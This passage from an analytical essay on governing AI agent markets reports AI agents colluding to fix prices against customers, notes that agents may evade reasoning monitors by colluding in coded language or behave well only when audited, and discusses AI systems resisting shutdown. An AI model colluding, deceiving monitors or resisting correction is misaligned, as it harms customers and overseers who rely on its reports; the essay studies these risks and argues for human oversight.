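Obadia and Greco believe they can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That is plausible for a simple exchange, since an escrow account works whatever the parties' motives. But even when the exchange is secure, an agent that misunderstands its user can still agree to the wrong deal.

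ARIA plans to test these ideas in the Arena. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, the programme has nearly £50 million, and the Arena will open in early 2027 as a physical space where agents run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA plans to score agents on whether they complete their tasks and follow their security policies. In one possible test, agents would earn points for finding the items their private lists have in common and lose points if any agent learned more than that. Cryptographers already have a method for this, but nobody would tell the agents to use it.

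The Arena has produced no results yet. ARIA funded a short project beforehand, in which Marro and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate contracts and turn them into smart contracts. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that the agents produced useful contracts and could enforce them, but he gives no success rates. He also describes the enforcement as impossible to undermine. That can be true only of terms that software can check, which excludes terms such as the quality of a translation.

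In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about the combined effects of huge numbers of such deals. They suggest deliberately designing agent markets and deciding how closely to connect them to the human economy. For example, if agents traded computing credits that nobody could exchange for money, a crash would disrupt their work but wouldn't wipe out anyone's savings. They also consider giving every user's agent the same starting budget. This would not make the agents equal, because more capable agents negotiate better deals, according to evidence cited by Reid and colleagues.

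| Proposal | What someone records | Who can read it | What someone can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian framework, in a shared marketplace | Signed logs and market-wide patterns | Each firm, investigators and, for some data, the marketplace | The marketplace can limit or suspend agents under agreed terms |
| NIST's identity project | Identities, permissions and actions | Mainly the organisation that runs the system | That organisation can refuse access |
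| EU AI Act | Events in high-risk systems | The firms, and authorities on request | The state can fine firms that don't keep logs |
| ARIA's direct contracts | Whatever the parties agree to prove | The parties | Only what the contract enforces |

ARIA's design is the only one in the table that lets no outsider see the deal. This protects honest firms from a prying platform, but it would equally protect sellers that agreed to overcharge their customers.

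### How quickly agents fix prices

Anthropic tested how sellers' agents behave when they can talk in private. It placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In a single round, such sellers should in theory undercut each other until the price is close to the wholesale price.

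The agents began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public price board.

Sellers with the same costs would charge the same price if they competed hard, so identical prices alone don't prove collusion. A price that stays well above cost would be a stronger sign, but Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were or how many games it ran. The explicit agreements on minimum prices are clearer evidence.

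The theory of repeated dealings helps explain why collusion comes so easily. If *n* sellers all keep their prices high, each gets 1/*n* of the total profit in every round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit once, then gets nothing if they respond with a permanent price war. Keeping prices high therefore pays if

(1/*n*) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means 1/(1 − δ) ≥ *n*.

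The left side of the second inequality is the expected number of rounds, including the current one. Three sellers need to expect only three rounds, and eight sellers need eight. Agents that changed prices every minute would complete eight rounds in less than ten minutes. The calculation assumes the other sellers notice an undercut at once, which a public price board makes easy.

Reid and colleagues also cite evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no direct way to communicate.

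It is also hard to rely on principals to prevent collusion between their agents. A firm has good reason to stop its agent from losing money or leaking secrets, but it profits from price-fixing at its customers' expense. If each firm monitored only its own agents, no one doing the monitoring would have a reason to object to price-fixing.

### Leniency and audits for agents

Competition authorities seldom see a cartel's meetings, so they give its members a reason to confess. Under a typical leniency programme, the first firm to report a cartel avoids the fine. If a seller expects to earn another €100,000 from a price agreement but would be fined €500,000 if it were exposed, staying silent is worth €100,000 − *p* × €500,000, where *p* is the chance of exposure. Confessing first gives up the profit but avoids the fine, so it is the better choice if *p* is above 20%. Each seller therefore has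 to consider the chance that another seller will confess, as well as the chance that the authority will discover the cartel itself.

A similar programme for agents would depend on principals finding out what their agents had done. A firm may not know that its agent has joined a cartel, so it would need to keep logs and search them. Making firms liable for their agents' price-fixing, even when they didn't know about it, would give them a reason to look. Firms could also instruct their agents to report any offer to fix prices. To stop agents from inventing offers to incriminate a rival, the authority could require messages signed by the rival. But a careful cartel would use one of the encrypted channels that let a recipient verify who wrote a message without being able to prove it to anyone else.

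Leniency for firms that confess doesn't help much when the firms never made an agreement. In the EU and the US, sellers that independently watch and match each other's public prices generally don't break competition law. An authority would need other tools to address such matching, such as the power to change how a market works. Britain's competition authority can already order such changes after an investigation, without proving that anyone broke the law.

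Audits could help with both kinds of collusion, because an authority can test a copy of an agent in a way that it can't test a sales manager. A competitive agent with costs of €10 should usually undercut simulated rivals that all charge €15, so one that stays at €15 round after round warrants further investigation. Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some tests that nobody is monitoring it and checking whether its behaviour changes. The auditor also needs evidence that the copy matches the agent the firm uses, which secure hardware could provide.

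Marketplaces could also watch prices for suspicious patterns and pause trading when they find one. But agents built on the same model tend to act alike, so ten sellers might raise their prices at the same time just because their costs rose. A marketplace that treated every simultaneous increase as collusion would punish many honest sellers.

Monitoring agents' written reasoning may catch more explicit plans, such as a decision to follow a rival's price rise. However, Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor flags, because the agents might learn to collude silently or in coded language.

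### How supporters of private dealing can answer

ARIA acknowledges the danger of collusion but has not solved it. Obadia and Greco note that teaching agents cryptography could help them "collude and cartelise against humans". Yet their list of new capabilities that agents could use to coordinate includes hiding communication from oversight. In February 2026 they also removed game theory, the field best suited to studying cartels, from the programme's core research areas.

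There are still good arguments against giving a platform access to everything. Reading private messages would not have helped in the second version of Anthropic's experiment, because the agents sent none. A platform that earns a percentage of every sale may also be reluctant to break up a cartel, because higher prices can increase its income.

Private talks among sellers help them collude, but a seller's private talks with a buyer can make collusion harder. If a seller offers a buyer a secret discount, its rivals can't see the lower price and don't know whom to punish. The kind of direct negotiation ARIA proposes could therefore weaken a cartel that relies on a public price board. The sellers might adapt by sharing sales totals, as the graphite cartel did with its calculator, so private discounts alone are unlikely to prevent collusion.

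Sellers could also prove that they set prices independently. Secure hardware could certify that a seller's program used only the seller's own costs and stock levels, without revealing either. This would rule out a secret agreement between agents during trading, but not one that the firms had made beforehand by choosing the same program, one that sets high prices.

As with contracts, penalties must be heavier when detection is rare. If audits alone expose one price-fixer in 50, the fine has to exceed €5 million to outweigh a gain of €100,000, and the authority would have to collect most fines that large by force. If sellers' fear of each other's confessions raised the chance of exposure to one in five, a fine above €500,000 would be enough, without anyone having to read more messages.

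## Arguments about transparency, privacy and freedom

Heavy fines for price-fixing work only if a state can collect them by force. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people need such a power to keep their agreements, and how closely it would have to monitor people. Most of their arguments are about humans, and several lead to different conclusions when applied to software agents.

### Whether cooperation needs a coercive power

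Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are nearly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others.
2. Equals who want the same thing and can't both have it become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first.
3. Only fear of a common power removes that reason.
4. Without such a power, people therefore live in a state of war, and nobody can rely on a promise.

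Hobbes also gave an argument that weakens this conclusion. He said it is unreasonable to break an agreement after the other side has kept its part, because nobody can survive alone and a known cheat can join a group only "by the error of them that receive him". This argument from reputation holds without a state as long as such errors are rare, but they are easy to make when agents can return under new names. Some agents may also be so much stronger than others that they need no allies, in which case neither the first premise nor the argument from reputation applies to them.

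Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property* also starts from self-interest but reaches a different conclusion. People leave each other's possessions alone because each gains if the others do the same. They don't need to promise this, just as two men can row a boat together without a promise. The rule takes hold gradually, as people learn how much trouble breaking it causes. The mailboxes on the Hugging Face attackers' message board spread in much the same way.

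But a rower notices at once when the other stops pulling, whereas a retailer may not notice careless translations for weeks. Hume didn't think convention was enough for a large society either. In *Of the origin of government*, he observed that people prefer a small gain now to a larger one later, and that each person's cheating encourages others, because nobody wants to be the only honest one. He proposed appointing magistrates who have an immediate interest in enforcing the rules. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, he wrote, but a thousand can't, because they struggle to agree on a plan and each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

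Hume's case for government is weaker for deals between two agents than for public goods. Developers may be able to build agents that care more about the future than people do, and a thousand agents could agree on a drainage plan in minutes, but each would still gain by letting the others pay. Hume's magistrates also had to have little or no stake in the injustices they judged, which rules out a marketplace that earns a share of every sale from acting as magistrate.

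### How a voluntary system could become a state

Robert Nozick tried to show in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* sets out the argument, which in outline runs:

1. People without a state would buy protection from competing agencies.
2. One agency or network would come to dominate, because disputes are cheaper to settle between clients of the same agency.
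3. It may stop outsiders from using risky methods to enforce their rights against its clients, provided it compensates those it puts at a disadvantage.
4. An agency that controls others' use of force in this way, and protects those outsiders as compensation, is a minimal state.

A minimal state, or "nightwatchman state", only protects people, property and contracts. Essential Scholars (2023) argue that protection agencies that always agreed would probably merge to save money, and that those that often fought would merge to avoid the losses from fighting, unless one of them won.

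Rothbard's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977) replied for the anarchists, who hold that even a minimal state violates rights by taxing people and suppressing its competitors. Nozick's state imposes no taxes, so the dispute is mainly about the third step, where he lets the agency override outsiders' rights if it compensates them. But later in his book he insists that nobody may take a person's property or labour without consent, even for fair compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that the agency would have no competitors to keep its prices down or its quality up.

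The first two steps could easily happen among AI agents. Buyers prefer the marketplace with the most sellers and the longest records, so one marketplace might absorb the others without forcing anyone to join. Excluding a supplier would then become coercive, since the supplier would have nowhere else to sell. Letting suppliers take their ratings and records with them to a rival marketplace would make this less likely.

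### When punishment would come too late

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the minimal state to space colonies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, took the idea from a passing remark in *AI 2040*. It argues that a single rogue colony might do irreparable harm, for instance by setting off a physical process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. It also argues that some colony among billions of galaxies would eventually do such harm, and that its neighbours might learn of it millions of years too late to respond. Forethought concludes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI that stays stronger than the colony and prevents a short list of such acts.

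Physicists don't know whether the worst of these harms are possible. But delay also matters in ordinary deals. Suppose, with the payoffs used earlier, that a defector's partner finds out only after *L* rounds. The defector gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation pays only if

δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

If two agents trade once a minute and a person takes four hours to check the work, *L* is 240, and each side has to expect about 346 further trades. Faster checks or an escrow account would solve that problem, but neither would help if the first offence destroyed the other party.

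Forethought lists serious drawbacks to the plan. People might permanently lock in a bad set of rules. A bug shared by identical nightwatchmen could endanger every colony, while varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one fails. Each nightwatchman might also have to watch every large industrial site in its star system. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

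A separate proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would use a superintelligent AI on Earth to prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. One reader doubted that powerful countries would accept an impartial judge, since they have rarely deferred to impartial human ones. Another asked what would replace war as the last resort when negotiations failed, because each side's bargaining position depends on what happens without an agreement.

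### Whether someone has to see everything

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the best-known argument that safety might one day require near-total surveillance:

1. Someone may invent a weapon that can destroy a city and that almost anybody can make.
2. Some people would use it whatever the penalty.
3. Only stopping them beforehand would then save civilisation, and the authorities could do that only by watching everyone.
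4. If such a weapon appears, civilisation therefore needs near-total surveillance to survive.

His example is a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would be impossible to deter. The second premise is the important one for AI agents, because reputation, deposits and the prospect of future business work only on those who have something to lose.

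Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI systems look for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He doesn't say whether anyone should build it. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

One objection to total surveillance is that it would flag too many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and the system catches every plotter but also flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would then flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people per plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, and in a world of 8 billion people, with 8,000 plotters,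 it would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

The other main objection is that surveillance could be abused. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more guarded and conventional. Brewer (2022) weighed the costs and benefits in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* and concluded that worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea.

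Bostrom's own examples also suggest narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. For harms that build up slowly, such as pollution, authorities can punish offenders afterwards and accept missing a few. Similarly, governments could monitor AI models with dangerous biological skills and the laboratories that sell the materials, without reading unrelated messages, such as those about translations. This would stop working if any downloadable model could supply the dangerous knowledge and the materials were as common as glass.

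### Letting everyone watch everyone

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the scientist and science fiction writer David Brin described two cities full of cameras, one where only the police see the pictures and another where everyone does and the cameras also cover the police. He preferred the second city because people need to see what the powerful do in order to hold them to account. Brin argued that cameras would become so small and cheap that the powerful would use them whatever the law said, so privacy laws would mainly stop ordinary people from watching back.

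The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that the same information is more useful to people who already have power. If a police officer and a driver show each other their identification, the officer can still arrest the driver. Brin's best reply is that the driver would be worse off if only the officer could see, because a recording of misconduct can persuade a court or newspaper to act. That helps only if there is a court or newspaper willing to act. In the first DeepMind swarm, everyone could see the fake proofs, but the honest agents couldn't remove them.

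If the retailer and the translation company opened all their logs to each other, each would learn the other's price limit. But a retailer with 20 other suppliers to choose from could use that knowledge to demand the lowest price the supplier would accept, while a supplier with one large customer could do little with it. Mutual transparency therefore works best when it covers whoever has power over others, such as the marketplace, and doesn't expose everyone's bargaining position.

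### What watching damages

In letters published in 1791, Jeremy Bentham described his design for the panopticon, a circular prison with an inspector at the centre. The inspector can't watch every cell at once, but the prisoners can't tell when he is watching, so they have to behave as though he always is. Bentham wanted the public to visit and monitor the inspector. Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), argued that people under such observation begin to police themselves, so the power over them works even when nobody is watching. He saw the same technique in schools, factories and hospitals.

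Random audits, which theorists favour because they deter cheating without checking everything, rely on the same uncertainty. But an audit can be limited to finished work, so the translation company can still work unobserved, whereas a prisoner in the panopticon has no unobserved place and never agreed to the arrangement. Audits also fail with an agent that can recognise them, since it can behave well only when it is being audited.

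Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that openness doesn't necessarily create trust. Deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and forced openness can make the available information less honest, because people who must publish everything have a reason to write evasively or leave out what might embarrass them. A defender of transparency can answer that secrecy makes deception easier to hide. O'Neill argues that people need claims they can check and question, which a large volume of published documents may not provide. For example, a signed review of 200 translations would be more useful to the retailer than a million lines of the supplier's logs.

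C. Thi Nguyen made a related argument in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021):

1. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders lack the training to understand.
2. Transparency makes experts justify themselves to outsiders.
3. They then either invent simpler reasons or avoid actions that they can't easily explain.
4. Transparency therefore damages the expertise that outsiders rely on.

For example, a translator may choose a loose phrase because the literal one sounds rude in Polish. A reviewer who compares the texts word by word will count it as a mistake, and the translator will learn to be literal. Workers in the factory Bernstein studied hid their faster methods from managers for a similar reason. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so a community has to trade one harm against the other. Having another expert check the work can reduce the harm from transparency,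 though experts may protect each other. The trade-off becomes harder with AI agents whose reasoning no person can follow, because their overseers can't tell expertise from misconduct.

Philip Pettit's account of freedom offers an argument against surveillance that doesn't depend on how the watched party behaves. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Someone who holds a complete record of another person's dealings, and may use it however they like, has this kind of power. Total surveillance would therefore reduce freedom even if the watcher never used the records.

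Critics of Philip Pettit, such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that nobody will use barely reduces it. Pettit can answer that a slave with a kind master still has to keep the master happy. A small supplier that depends on one marketplace may likewise avoid criticising it, even if the marketplace has behaved fairly so far.

But Pettit's argument doesn't support abolishing coercive power. He thinks laws don't make people unfree if those people control the laws, and without any law a small supplier could be at the mercy of a large retailer. He would object much less to a platform with a narrow remit, published rules and a right of appeal than to one that answers to nobody.

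### Voluntary cooperation between unequal parties

Some writers want voluntary cooperation to remain the basis of society as AI systems become more capable. In *Skim the Manual*, a chapter of a book written with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann (2025) describes it as a focal point, something people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. Countries often settle on a river as their border for this reason. Duettmann argues that most parties gain more from a world in which anyone can refuse a deal than from a free-for-all, and that each exception a party makes for itself weakens the rule that protects it. If power is spread widely enough, the others can also unite against anyone who breaks the rule.

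One of Duettmann's examples is the US Constitution. Each political faction would like to rewrite it, but fears what the others would put in its place. Another example is the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which named powers that an injured party could call on for help. It shows that a system with many centres of power may still depend on force. A reader who liked the chapter's idea saw another weakness in it, since a huge number of very different parties would have to adopt such a system quickly.

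The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, like ARIA, expects agents to make it cheap. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building. Each neighbour's agent privately enters the lowest payment that neighbour would accept, and software combines these amounts into one offer. To discourage absurd demands, the neighbours could pay tax on the value they claim for their homes. At a rate of 1%, someone who valued their home at $10 million in order to block the project would owe $100,000 a year.

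Krier doesn't think bargaining between AI agents could replace the state. Courts would still have to make people pay what their agents had agreed to, and governments would have to ban acts such as making a pathogen, which nobody should be able to buy permission for. Someone also has to decide who starts with which rights. If a factory has a right to pollute, its neighbours must pay it for clean air, but if they have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them. A poor farmer might sell that right cheaply just because he needs cash. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for poor people, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. These measures would make representation more equal, but rich people could still outbid poor people in decisions settled by payment.

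A more basic objection is that the weaker side may have nothing the stronger side needs. The usual reply, based on the principle of comparative advantage, is that even a party that is worse at everything can find work, because the stronger party's time is limited and it gains by concentrating on what it does best. But this shows only that trade is better than no dealings at all, and the stronger party may have a third option.

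Suppose an AI system earns 5 a year by trading with a farmer but could earn 100 by taking over his land. It will leave him alone only if taking the land would cost it more than 95 a year. People respect one another's property but have cleared much of the forest where orangutans live, and AI systems might likewise keep agreements among themselves while ignoring humans. Consent also does little to protect someone who can't tell a good offer from a bad one.

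Supporters of voluntary cooperation could respond that the same rules should protect both human property and the AI systems' own holdings. An AI system that seized a farmer's land would then weaken its own claims. This seems the most promising answer, but the rules have to be in place before AI systems become strong enough not to need human consent, and AI systems must not be able to remove the protections for humans later.

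### Whose privacy is at stake

Reading an agent's logs is most likely to harm the people the agent works for. Krier imagines an agent that charges diesel trucks more to use the street because its owner's child has asthma. An agent like this would hold a detailed profile of its owner's health, habits and finances. Total surveillance of agents would therefore be surveillance of people, and the arguments of Foucault and Pettit would apply even if agents themselves have no moral claims.

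Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over their profiles, and suggests protecting them with zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy. Prices can still reveal private information. If one house charges trucks ten times what its neighbours charge, a driver's agent can guess that someone there is ill. A single fee for the whole street would hide which household it was. The logs also contain information about people other than the owner, such as the translators named in a supplier's messages, and the owner's consent doesn't cover them.

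Whether an agent has any claim to privacy or freedom of its own is a separate question. Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argues that people own and are responsible for their machines and shouldn't build any to which they would owe moral duties. On that view, reading an agent's reasoning can't wrong the agent. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that some AI systems may realistically become conscious, or agents in a morally important sense, in the near future, so companies should start assessing them. Even an agent that mattered morally might have no claim to privacy. Whether it had one could depend on whether observation harmed it or frustrated something it cared about.

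By Pettit's test, an owner who can copy, alter or delete an agent has more power over it than any master had over a slave. But this is wrong only if the agent is the kind of being that can be free, which the two sides dispute.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein avoid that dispute in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue for some rights on the grounds that these would protect people:

1. A capable AI system with goals of its own may expect humans to shut it down or change it, and humans may expect it to resist, so each side has a reason to strike first.
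2. If the system could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could gain from trading over and over.
3. Each side would then have future gains to lose by attacking.
4. Humans would therefore be safer if they gave such systems these rights.

This argument applies Hume's solution to a problem Hobbes described. It supports a right to trade more directly than a right to privacy. An AI system could use its property to gain power, and the argument weakens if humans eventually have nothing to sell. It doesn't apply to the translation company's agent if that agent only pursues the company's goals.

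### Putting human oversight first for now

Many people who work on AI safety think that, at least for now, human oversight of agents should outweigh the agents' independence. They argue that nobody can yet reliably verify an AI system's values. People lose little by being able to correct a system whose values are good, and that ability could prevent a disaster if the values are bad. They conclude that agents should not resist correction until people have better ways to check them.

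A well-meaning agent might agree to ask a person before acting because asking can produce better results on average. Suppose it thinks that an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 for its principal and a 5% chance of losing 100. Acting alone is worth 4.5 on average. If a person can recognise and block the bad cases, asking first is worth 9.5, minus the cost of that person's time. Leaving that cost aside, asking is still better unless the person also blocks more than about half of the good cases. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar choice and finds that an agent has a reason to let a person switch it off as long as it is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses sensibly. An agent that is certain it is right has no such reason, even if it is wrong.

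The best reply is that humans can have bad values too, and that an obedient agent is useful to a criminal or a tyrant. But an agent can accept correction without obeying every order. It could openly refuse to help fix prices without deceiving its principal or preventing anyone from shutting it down. It is harder to say how long "for now" should last, because the companies that profit from agents' work may also decide whether the agents are trustworthy.

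This view offers much less guidance on peers and platforms. It gives the translation company a strong claim to inspect and correct its own agent, but it gives the retailer's agent no authority over that agent. Agents that defer too readily to one another can make things worse, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A marketplace doesn't automatically provide human oversight because people run it, since they may want the drafts for commercial reasons.

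Krier suggests that agents put the law first, then their provider's terms, and then the user's wishes. This order helps when the three conflict, but two agents in one deal may have different providers and be subject to different countries' laws. If the retailer's agent proposes something illegal, the translation company's agent can refuse and tell its own principal. The priority of human oversight doesn't supply the rules for deciding whether it should also tell the marketplace or the police, and hand over messages that contain the retailer's private information.
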